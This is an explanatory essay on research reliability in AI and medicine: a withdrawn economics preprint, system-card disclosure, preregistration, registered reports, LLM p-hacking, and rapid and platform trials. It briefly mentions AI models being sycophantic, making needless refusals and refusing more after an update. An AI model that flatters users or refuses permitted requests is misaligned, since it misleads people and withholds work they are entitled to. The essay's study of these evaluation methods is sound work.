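A journal might not have caught the problem. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the top journals in the field. According to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector by a writer trained in materials science, he said on his website that the journal had asked him to revise and resubmit it. If so, the referees had read the paper without rejecting it, but the only evidence for this is his own word.

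The BS Detector argues that the paper would have passed peer review, because its clearest faults were in materials science and the journal's referees would have been economists. For example, Toner-Rodgers measured the novelty of metal alloys and polymers on a single scale. The blogger considers this close to meaningless without a very sophisticated adjustment, which the paper never mentions.

This seems right about ordinary review. Acemoglu and Autor could question the author in person, which referees cannot do, and they were still impressed at first. A journal that demanded the raw data or contacted the company would have had a much better chance of finding the problem. But an email to a corningresearch.com address might not have helped, since whoever controlled that domain could have answered in Corning's name.

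Posting the paper early helped expose it, because Elkan could read it without being a referee. But only two professors and a confidential committee heard his doubts, while the paper reached Congress and a central bank. The BS Detector suggests that a comment section on arXiv would have brought the economists and the materials scientists together sooner. A public notice that MIT was investigating would also have helped, though universities are reluctant to issue one before they know whether a student has done anything wrong.

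### System cards and the companies that write them

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card or technical report describing what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangers and what safeguards surround it. The evidence therefore covers a model that has only just come out. For the first weeks, this document is often the only detailed evidence on the model's safety, so governments and customers can hardly ignore it.

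But the developer has an interest in the result. It chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what counts as safe enough, and it earns money only if it releases the model. Outside testers such as SecureBio provide some independence, though they need the developer's permission to test a model before release.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can mislead without falsifying anything, by withholding unfavourable findings, publishing favourable ones and funding academics who already agree with them. In one of its cases, four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its virtual reality products. Meta replied that it would have deleted such data only to protect children's privacy.

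Companies can also tilt a study through its design. In research on whether its platform improved well-being, Meta counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, and the usual limit is 0.05. When Meta worked with academics on possible harm to the 2020 US election, the team used a stricter rule that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. The correction raised the p-value to 0.076, so the team did not count the effect as significant, although it would have been significant under the rule Meta used for well-being.

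Correcting for many tests is good practice, and the stricter rule was probably the better one. But using one standard for benefits and another for harms is misleading. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company can also try several designs in private and preregister only the one that gives the answer it wants.

Most of their evidence comes from social media. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often the same things happen there, but the incentives are similar. The parts of a system card that hurt the developer, such as a test on which the new model does worse than the old one, deserve more weight because the company had no commercial reason to invent them.

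### What developers withhold

Readers of a system card often can't check its claims because the developer withholds the materials they would need. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out that in most of machine learning, more important results require more disclosure. They find that the reverse is often true of safety claims about frontier models, the most capable ones available. For instance, a developer may report that outside experts found no uplift above its danger threshold for biological weapons, but Vishwarupe and colleagues say developers almost never publish the procedure behind such a claim or their reasons for the threshold.

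They also cite a 2025 index that gave major developers an average transparency score of 40 out of 100. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much their test questions overlapped with their training data. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

The main example Vishwarupe and colleagues use is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as disclosure at its most cooperative, but Anthropic blacked out important sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not repeat the tests behind the company's safety claims.

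Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. Questions that test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may also help that person, and a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards certainly would. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may learn the answers in training. Developers have commercial reasons too. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety.

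Developers withhold more information than the danger of publishing it can justify. Nobody could build a weapon from the instructions given to human graders, the number of attempts the model had or the exact version tested. Anthropic has shown that some tests can be made repeatable. In one of its evaluations, the model searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, to require authors to list every safety claim in a paper along with the materials needed to check it. How strong a claim the authors may make would then depend on who can see those materials:

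| Who can see the materials | When this applies | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Publication adds no serious risk | Whatever the evidence supports |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | Publication would be dangerous, but private review is possible | A strong claim with stated limits |
| Nobody outside | Even private review is not feasible | Background only, not that a model is safe to release |

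The last row is the most useful part of the plan. A developer could keep a dangerous test secret but could no longer use it as proof of safety. Reviewers would also check whether the secrecy was justified, so that authors could not label everything dangerous.

The proposal would not reach system cards directly, because developers publish those without needing a conference to accept them. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect an indirect effect, since system cards cite NeurIPS papers and other conferences have copied NeurIPS rules before. A company that disliked the rule could still avoid it by making its safety claims only on its website. Confidential review could also finish too late to inform the decision to release a model. A regulator or a large customer could apply the same three levels to system cards without waiting for NeurIPS.

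### Preprints in public comments on AI rules

Preprints already make up a large part of the research that people send to US regulators. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. They used an AI model to extract the sources and checked whether each research article had passed peer review by the day of the comment. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints.

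The percentage counts citations, so a preprint that ten organisations cited counts ten times. The commenters cited 921 different preprints. Journals or conferences later published 401 of them (43.5%).

The other 520 were not necessarily bad. Some were so recent that they may still have been under review, and some authors never submit their preprints anywhere. Tran and colleagues use peer review to find out how early research reaches policymakers, and expressly not as a measure of quality. They also did not examine why a commenter cited a paper, or whether any agency changed a rule because of it. The 41.9% therefore shows that regulators receive a great deal of research before journals have checked it, but it does not measure the quality of that research.

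The study does give a reason to check who wrote a preprint. Businesses cited less research than universities did, and their comments relied mostly on websites. When businesses cited research by their own staff, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further work. But when businesses cited their own preprints, an interested party was giving the regulator research that no journal or conference had yet reviewed.

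## Registered reports and preregistration

Critics may find a design flaw in a preprint or a system card, but by then only a new study can fix it. With a registered report, reviewers critique the design before the researchers collect any data.

### Two rounds of review

At Stage 1, the authors send a journal their research question, any hypotheses, a detailed method and a plan for analysing the data. Reviewers can improve the design at this stage, when it is still easy to change. If the plan passes, the journal grants in-principle acceptance. Cambridge University Press's *Registered Reports* defines this as a commitment to publish the results whatever they are, as long as the authors follow the method they proposed. The authors then usually deposit the approved plan in a public archive, sometimes under a temporary embargo, before carrying out the study.

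At Stage 2, researchers submit the complete paper, and reviewers check that the study followed the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains that editors cannot reject the paper because of its results or new doubts about the method. They can reject it if the study fails a quality check set out in the plan. In a chatbot trial, for example, the plan might require evidence that people in the chatbot group used the chatbot.

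Preregistration alone requires much less than a registered report. A researcher uploads a dated plan to a site such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, but nobody has to review it and no journal commits to publishing the results. The plan may be vague or rely on a bad test, and the researcher can still leave an uninteresting result unpublished. Bean and colleagues preregistered their medical chatbot trial this way, so *Nature Medicine*'s reviewers first saw the design when it was too late to change it.

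Peer Community In (PCI) Registered Reports is a free service that runs both stages of review independently of journals. Some journals have agreed to publish the papers it recommends without further review. If authors withdraw after in-principle acceptance, the service publishes their plan and the reason they withdrew, so they cannot withdraw unnoticed to hide an unwelcome result.

### Fewer positive results

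*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Some simple arithmetic suggests that the higher figure is the strange one. If half of all hypotheses are true, and studies detect a true effect 80% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time, the share of positive results should be:

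0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%

Nobody knows what share of psychologists' hypotheses are true. But even if all of them were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting an effect would support only 80% of them.

The 52-point gap probably overstates the format's effect. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors who are sure of publication may test riskier ideas, and that unusually careful researchers may be more likely to choose registered reports. Scheel and colleagues also found the ordinary papers by searching 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and papers that use it may not be typical. They call a reduction in bias only a plausible factor in the gap.

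The evidence for filing a plan without review is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) describes two comparisons in which preregistered psychology studies had positive results less often than other studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). Both comparisons counted registered reports among the preregistered studies, so neither isolates the effect of filing a plan without review.

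### The time Stage 1 takes

Stage 1 review typically adds several months before research can start, according to Chambers and Tzavella. It can take longer in fields with strict ethics rules, because the journal and the ethics committee may each insist on approving a precise plan, and researchers who change the plan for one must get the other to approve it again.

PCI Registered Reports tells authors to expect the first round of review to take four to eight weeks. It also offers a faster track called scheduled review, in which authors first send a one-page summary of the study. If the summary is suitable, an editor recruits reviewers and books a single week for the review, at least six weeks ahead. Meanwhile, the authors write the full plan. Chambers (2021), one of the service's founders, says the wait after full submission then falls from weeks to days. Only the first round can go this fast,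 because reviewers can't be booked for a revision until it's clear what needs revising. All these times are the organisers' own descriptions, not measurements of how long authors waited.

Authors who cannot delay data collection may begin before their plan is accepted. PCI Registered Reports then gives the study a lower rating for protection against bias, and some journals will not accept studies with that rating. Reviewers may also reject a plan if it is too late to correct its faults.

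Stage 2 review recovers some of this time because reviewers do not reopen the debate about methods. But if the Stage 1 plan names the AI model to be studied, that model ages during the review just as it would if the review came at the end.

### One experiment, 2,430 ways

AI researchers particularly need to fix their plans in advance because their experiments are so quick and cheap to repeat. A psychologist must recruit more people to try another version of an experiment, while a researcher studying a language model can change a few words in the prompt and get new results in seconds, for pennies. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that this makes it easy for researchers to keep searching until they find the result they want, even unintentionally. Standard benchmarks leave less room for this than studies of how models behave, where the researcher often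 writes both the questions and the scoring rules.

To show how much room there is, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The experiment covered every combination of these choices:

9 models × 3 system prompts × 3 distances between the number and a sensible answer × 3 ways of presenting the number × 5 questions × 2 rules for outliers = 2,430

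For each combination, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero if the number had no effect, positive if it pulled estimates towards itself and negative if it pushed them away. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, but the models' scores ranged from clearly negative to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore have reported that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all or that they do the reverse, and could have defended the method in each case. They could even have picked three models from different companies that happened to agree and presented them as a robustness check.

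Not all of this spread comes from arbitrary choices, since some questions may really produce more anchoring than others. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and does not claim to settle whether models anchor. But someone who reads a paper about one combination cannot see the results of the other 2,429.

Vaccaro's template for preregistering such experiments fixes the following before data collection:

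- the exact model version, and for models reached over the internet, the version of the interface and the date of access
- settings such as temperature (which controls how random the answers are), random seeds, length limits and the number of retries
- the full wording of every prompt, including any examples given to the model
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
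- what happens to refusals and unusable answers
- the model and prompt that will do the scoring, if an AI model scores the answers
- every model, prompt and setting that will serve as a robustness check, with a promise to report them all
- which analyses test a hypothesis and which only explore
- what data, code and raw output the authors will share.

The authors must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried, and confirm that the main data collection has not begun. A plan can include decisions that depend on early results if the authors state the rule in advance. For example, they might commit to giving the model more context if it gets fewer than 20% of pilot questions right.

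The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who suspects a result can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that a rerun can confirm only the published version and reveals nothing about abandoned ones. That seems right, and low cost strengthens the case for a plan, because cost used to be the main limit on how many versions a researcher could try. A dishonest researcher could still run every version first, register the one that worked and lie about the pilot work, but the template would document the lie, which makes it riskier than an omission.

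### When the named model is superseded

A plan that names an exact model version can go out of date before the study runs. Suppose that soon after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, a team had sent a journal a plan to study people using it in ChatGPT. If Stage 1 took several months, the journal might have accepted the plan in principle around the new year. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so the team would have had about six weeks to run the study. ASHA, the US association for speech and hearing specialists, typically suggests a year for this step.

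Under the rules of PCI Registered Reports, authors who need to switch models after their plan is accepted must consult the editor before they finish collecting data. The editor can approve a change that is scientifically essential and adds little risk of bias, but a more substantial change sends the paper back to Stage 1. A switch of models could be treated either way. If the authors have already tried several replacements, they could also choose one based on its results, which the plan was meant to prevent.

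### Registering a rule for choosing the model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, turn the arrival of new models into a safeguard. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Their protocol, published in June 2026, has four steps:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on existing models.
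2. Preregister all of them, with a rule that defines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

Nobody outside the developer can tune a prompt to an unreleased model. The rule for choosing a model must be precise enough for a stranger to tell whether a new release qualifies. It might list model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family or if the chosen model gives too many unusable answers.

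Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models classified 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so a finding that AI wrote a sizeable share of them would be false. In the second, models read pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person ate fewer calories. The person ate less on the second day in about half the pairs, so a dishonest researcher would want the models to pick that day more often, to make it look as if a diet had worked.

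The team ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some prompts were neutral, and others nudged the model, for example by describing the diet as promising. The team counted a combination as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or to pick the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same combination also worked on the next model released.

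| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

For the last row, Thomas and colleagues followed their own protocol. They registered the plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, only one worked on Grok 4.20. Seven cases are too few for a reliable percentage.

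Chance could explain much of the food-diary result. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Many of these "hacks" may therefore have been luck. About 69% of lucky results would fail to repeat on a fresh set of guesses, which is close to the 72.7% that the protocol blocked. Thomas and colleagues calculate that a result from 100 pairs must reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two results in their food-diary table do. The protocol would still have stopped these false findings, since a lucky result has to pass a second test. But this task gives little evidence that deliberately biased prompts fail on new models.

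Thomas and colleagues also considered researchers who try to cheat the protocol by registering the combination that worked best on the latest model or most often in the past. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one combination. When the team altered the food data so that the second day really was lower more often, testing on the next model detected the difference about as reliably as repeating the test on the same model.

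Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model.

A registered report could include the same rule. In the following example, which uses real release dates, an invented team wants to know whether chatbots correct users' false medical beliefs. Reviewers approve the team's plan to test the first eligible model released after acceptance.

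| Date in 2026 | The study | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 5 February | The team sends a one-page summary for scheduled review | |
| 19 to 25 March | Reviewers read the full plan | |
| 13 April | After revisions, the plan wins in-principle acceptance | |
| 16 April | Testing begins on Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 30 April | The team posts its results as a preprint | |
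| 27 May | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 |

When the results appear, the tested model is 14 days old and has no successor. If the plan had named Claude Opus 4.6, the model would have been 85 days old and already succeeded by another. An automated test can finish before a successor appears, but a trial with people might not. Eight weeks with participants, as in the medical chatbot trial, would have run until 11 June, two weeks after Claude Opus 4.8 appeared.

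Thomas and colleagues designed the protocol for studies that use a model as a measuring instrument, for example to sort documents. In those studies, if an effect disappears on the next model, the first result was probably unreliable. But when a safety study tests the model itself, the effect may disappear because the new model is safer. A safety team could register a test of both the current model and the next one, which would help it tell an unreliable finding from a real change.

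### Preregistration in AI safety testing

Few AI safety researchers seem to use any of these methods. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", though this is one researcher's judgement rather than a count. Registered reports must be at least as rare, since each includes a preregistered plan. When Chambers and Tzavella wrote their review, 295 journals, mostly in the life and social sciences, offered registered reports and had published 483 of them.

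*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) offers a step-by-step procedure for teams that test AI systems, especially small teams without an established routine. In the first three stages, the team sets its goals, designs the evaluation and writes a project plan. It then preregisters before starting the later stages. The team may return to an earlier stage if something doesn't work, but it has to record and justify the change. The results of one round can also lead to new goals and a second round.

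Carro and colleagues note that the largest developers give very little information in their system cards about why they include certain benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. Readers could see which tests were missing if there were a registered list. Carro and colleagues apply the procedure to six varied cases, so it is flexible enough to use, but they have not yet shown that teams who follow it produce more reliable results. The procedure includes neither Stage 1 review nor a promise to publish.

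*Safety Under Scaffolding* is a large preregistered safety study. A scaffold is software that organises how a model works on a task, for example by splitting the task into parts. Developers usually run safety benchmarks on the model alone, so Gringras tested whether the scores still hold inside a scaffold. He preregistered his hypotheses, the main analysis and a margin of two percentage points within which he would treat two scores as equivalent on OSF. He gave six leading models questions from four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 62,808 records.

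The analysis covered 60,112 responses and excluded 2,696, mostly because a provider had answered 2,000 sycophancy questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Two of the three scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and then combines the answers.

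Gringras also registered four predictions about particular benchmarks, and only one came true. For instance, he expected scaffolds not to affect truthfulness, but map-reduce cut that score by 19.3 points. Without registration, he could have presented all four results as expected.

The models were the versions available in February 2026, and the paper went online in March, so a researcher can preregister a large automated test and still publish while the models are new. But Gringras was still revising the paper in October. The revisions kept the 7.3-point drop but changed another headline figure, which measures how far one overall safety score can be relied on, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In an early summary, Gringras reported this figure as 0.000 and concluded that model rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". The October version gives it as 0.251, with an uncertainty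 range of 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to support the earlier claim.

### Poor measures, surprises and broken plans

The same study illustrates three common objections to preregistration. One is that a plan cannot fix a poor measure. Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, but they turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses a certain mechanism. He registered a replacement in an addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison task with no safety content. Filing the plan did not prevent the mistake, but Stage 1 reviewers who read a few of the questions would probably have caught it. This is the best argument for choosing a registered report over a plan that nobody checks.

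A preregistered plan can also lock in a flawed scoring method. Gringras found that identifying refusals by keyword search, instead of having a language model judge the answers, would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

Others worry that strict plans discourage the unplanned exploration that leads to surprises. Gringras's most useful finding came from exploration. When he looked into the drop under map-reduce, he noticed that the scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing on the parts. In a further experiment, he found that safety scores on the same questions differed by about 5 to 20 points depending on whether the model chose from a list or answered freely. The two formats needed different scoring methods, which may account for some of the gap. He labelled this experiment exploratory, although he had fixed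 its design in advance. Registered reports allow unplanned analyses under a separate heading. Chambers and Tzavella accept that the format does not suit purely exploratory research, so a team looking for unknown failures in a new model should explore first and register a test of whatever it finds.

The last objection is that researchers often depart from their plans. Gringras lists nine departures and marks four as resolved. The other five include adding a sixth model, replacing the main statistical method and, through a configuration error, giving the scaffolded models half the planned space for their answers. Any of these could have biased the results, but because Gringras lists them, critics know what to check and can ask him to rerun the analysis without the extra model or with the original method.

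## Rapid-cycle randomized trials

A registered report protects a study against biased analysis, but the researchers still have to recruit people and wait for results. A rapid-cycle trial avoids most of the recruiting by testing a service on its existing users. Websites constantly run such tests, called A/B tests, by showing different versions of a page to different visitors. Hospitals have been slower to try them. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes how NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, completed ten rapid-cycle trials in a year.

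### Telephone calls after a hospital stay

In one year, NYU Langone's staff made about 19,000 calls to patients who had recently gone home, hoping to keep them from needing to come back. Nobody knew whether the calls worked. One of the group's hospitals was starting its own calls and had too few staff to phone everyone, so the team used the shortage to run a trial:

1. **Choose a routine service.** It should reach many people and have an outcome that appears quickly and that staff already record. The calls qualified because the hospital discharges patients every day and records who returns.
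2. **Write a short plan with the staff who run the service.** The team's template covers the target group, the outcomes, possible side effects, the usual rate of the outcome and the expected weekly numbers. The team also files a protocol on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which is a form of preregistration.
3. **Split people into groups.** The hospital's software could not randomize the callers' list. The team therefore filtered out every patient with an even record number, and staff phoned only those with odd numbers.
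4. **Read the outcome from existing records.** The calls ran for three months, and the team waited one more month to count returns. The trial covered 3,267 patients.
5. **Decide.** The two groups did not differ in how much emergency or hospital care they used within 30 days, or in how they rated their stay. When one version of a service does better, NYU Langone makes it the standard for everyone. When a service has no effect, managers can change it or give the staff other work.
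6. **Test the next version.** For its calls about annual check-ups, the team ran three cycles of about six weeks, each time comparing the best script so far with new wording.

Splitting patients by odd and even numbers is only pseudorandom, as Horwitz and colleagues note. Anyone who knows the rule can predict who will get a call, so a doctor could, for instance, take more care over the patients who will not. That seems unlikely here, and the two groups were similar in size and demographics.

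The central team cost less than $350,000 a year, or under $35,000 per trial. It also avoided a long ethics review, because the hospital's ethics board classed the projects as quality improvement rather than research. Patients were not asked for consent and could not opt out.

In return for that freedom, Horwitz and colleagues use the method only to improve the delivery of care that doctors already accept. Testing whether a treatment works or is safe requires an ordinary clinical trial. By that rule, a hospital could use the method to compare two ways of reminding doctors to check an AI tool's suggestions, but not to find out whether an untested diagnostic chatbot harms patients.

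A fast trial can also be badly designed. In its first project, NYU Langone compared two versions of an on-screen alert about flu vaccination and assigned the versions by patient. Nurses look after many patients, so almost every nurse saw both versions. For the next alert, about helping patients stop smoking, the team assigned versions by practice instead. That trial took four weeks and covered 15,353 visits, and the most effective version told doctors they could bill for the service.

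### AI note-taking in clinics

Hospitals have begun to test AI this way, mostly with tools that listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's notes. UCLA Health randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or neither for two months, ending in January 2025. Physicians with Nabla cut the time they spent writing each note by 9.5% compared with those who had neither tool, while those with DAX Copilot saved no significant amount of time. Testing either product alone would have given a misleading picture of AI note-taking in general.

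UW Health, in Wisconsin, ran a longer trial of another product, with 66 clinicians over 24 weeks. It randomly assigned the clinicians to three groups that started using the tool six weeks apart. Those still waiting served as the comparison, so UW Health did not have to deny the tool to anyone. Clinicians reported less burnout when they had the tool.

The pilot before that trial may be more instructive. It began in June 2024 with 20 clinicians, and staff soon noticed that the share of recorded diagnosis codes supported by the notes had fallen from 79% to 35%. The cause was the new note template, not the AI's medical knowledge. The template had stopped copying in diagnoses that doctors had entered elsewhere. The hospital changed it in July, and accuracy recovered. Staff could see such a large drop without a randomized trial, but only because the hospital's coders were checking the codes, which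 took them almost 600 hours during the pilot.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial that ends quickly is useful only if it includes enough people. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a standard formula gives the number needed in each arm, as researchers call the groups in a trial:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in each arm who have the outcome. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

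Suppose 10% of patients normally return to hospital and a new service might lower that to 8%:

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

The trial needs about 3,200 people in each arm, or 6,400 in all. The number depends mostly on the difference between the two rates, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

| Change to detect | People per arm | Total |
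|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 55 | 110 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 860 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 470,000 |

The NYU Langone call trial had about 1,630 patients per arm. If 10% of patients normally returned to hospital, the trial had only about an even chance of detecting a fall to 8%. Such a fall would matter because it would spare 380 of every 19,000 patients a return. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from the calls, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

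The script trials were smaller still, with 300 to 400 patients per cycle. If 30% of patients book a check-up after a call, a cycle of that size has 80% power only if the new script raises bookings to about 44%. Horwitz and colleagues report small improvements in every cycle, some of which may have been due to chance. A hospital loses very little by picking the wrong one of two harmless telephone scripts, but the same mistake would matter a great deal if it were choosing between two versions of a chatbot that advises patients with chest pain.

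Most studies of AI uplift are small by this standard. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The median study had 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in success from 50% to 75% (first row of the table).

### What a short trial cannot see

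The most serious limitation of rapid-cycle trials is that they can miss rare harms. If AI doubled the rate of an injury that normally affects one person in 10,000, researchers would need about 470,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 19,000 patients a year, NYU Langone would take about 25 years to enroll that many. If none of the n people in a trial is injured, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3/n, by a rule of thumb. A trial of 1,600 people with no injuries therefore could not rule out a rate of about one in 530.

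An AI company with millions of users could recruit 470,000 people in a day, but it usually can't see what happens to them. If a user follows bad medical advice and ends up in intensive care, the hospital records it, but the company doesn't find out. The hospital has too few patients to study rare medical harms alone, so a trial would probably need both to share data, which would raise privacy problems.

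Short trials also miss slow effects. A six-week trial would not show whether doctors who rely on AI notes gradually get worse at spotting errors in them, or whether teenagers become attached to a chatbot over many months. Benefits can take time as well. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first and perhaps much more after six months of practice. A short study of misuse may therefore make a model look safer than it will be once people learn to use it.

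A team could run the trial for longer, but then the model may change. Another expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that researchers unaware of such a change would be "comparing apples and oranges." If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the result describes a changing product. The comparison becomes less fair if some participants get the update before others. The experts want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. That would make the result easier to interpret, though by the end nobody outside the study may still be using that version.

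### Trials that add and drop arms

Researchers could run one trial that stays open rather than start a new one for every model. In this design, called a platform trial, several treatments share a single control group under one protocol. Researchers drop an arm when it has clearly failed or succeeded, and add arms as new treatments appear. Testing four drugs takes five groups of patients in a platform trial, compared with eight in separate trials.

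The best-known example is RECOVERY, which University of Oxford researchers launched in March 2020 for COVID-19 patients in British hospitals. Doctors entered a patient's details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. The main outcome was death within 28 days. On 5 June, one day after the retraction of the *Lancet* study on hydroxychloroquine, the RECOVERY team announced that hydroxychloroquine had no benefit and stopped enrolling patients in that arm. Eleven days later it announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone, 22.9% died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care alone. In September the team added an arm for a new antibody treatment.

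RECOVERY was fast partly because it was large. Detecting a difference of that size requires about 3,700 people per arm, by the formula above.

Researchers who watch results as they come in also need strict rules about when to stop. If they check five times during a trial and stop as soon as a result passes the usual threshold, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Researchers running platform trials therefore set the number of checks in advance or require stronger evidence at the early ones.

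In an AI trial, each arm could use a different model. A new model would enter the trial on release, and an old one would leave when its developer withdrew it. The control group would use no AI, or whatever people normally use.

A new model should be compared only with people who joined the control group in the same months as the model's users. Suppose 1,000 people in the control group attempt a task during the first half of the year and 30% succeed. In the second half, search engines improve, and 40% of another 1,000 succeed. A new model is added to the trial in July, and 42% of its users succeed. The model adds two percentage points over the control group from the same months, but it would seem to add seven if it were compared with the whole control group, whose average is 35%.

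The safest comparison uses only control participants who joined after the new model entered the trial, since they could have been assigned to it. This discards some data, so the trial needs more people or more time. Statisticians can instead estimate how results drift over time and correct for it, but the correction usually assumes that the drift affects every arm equally. That assumption is doubtful with AI, because people might become much better at using chatbots while getting no better at using a search engine.

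Comparing separate trials is even riskier, because the participants differ too. One expert cited by Paskov and colleagues said that if a study were repeated six months later, conditions would have changed even with the same people, because they would have become more familiar with language models.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The most ambitious trial of AI uplift so far shows how hard it is to be both fast and certain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. AI models had started to beat experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether that ability would help someone with almost no laboratory experience.

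The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025, without training in the tasks or help from staff. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

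The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI users succeeding anywhere from about a quarter as often to more than two and a half times as often as people without AI.

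The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, a gap that about 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling would take about 320 people per arm by the formula above, more than four times as many as the trial had.

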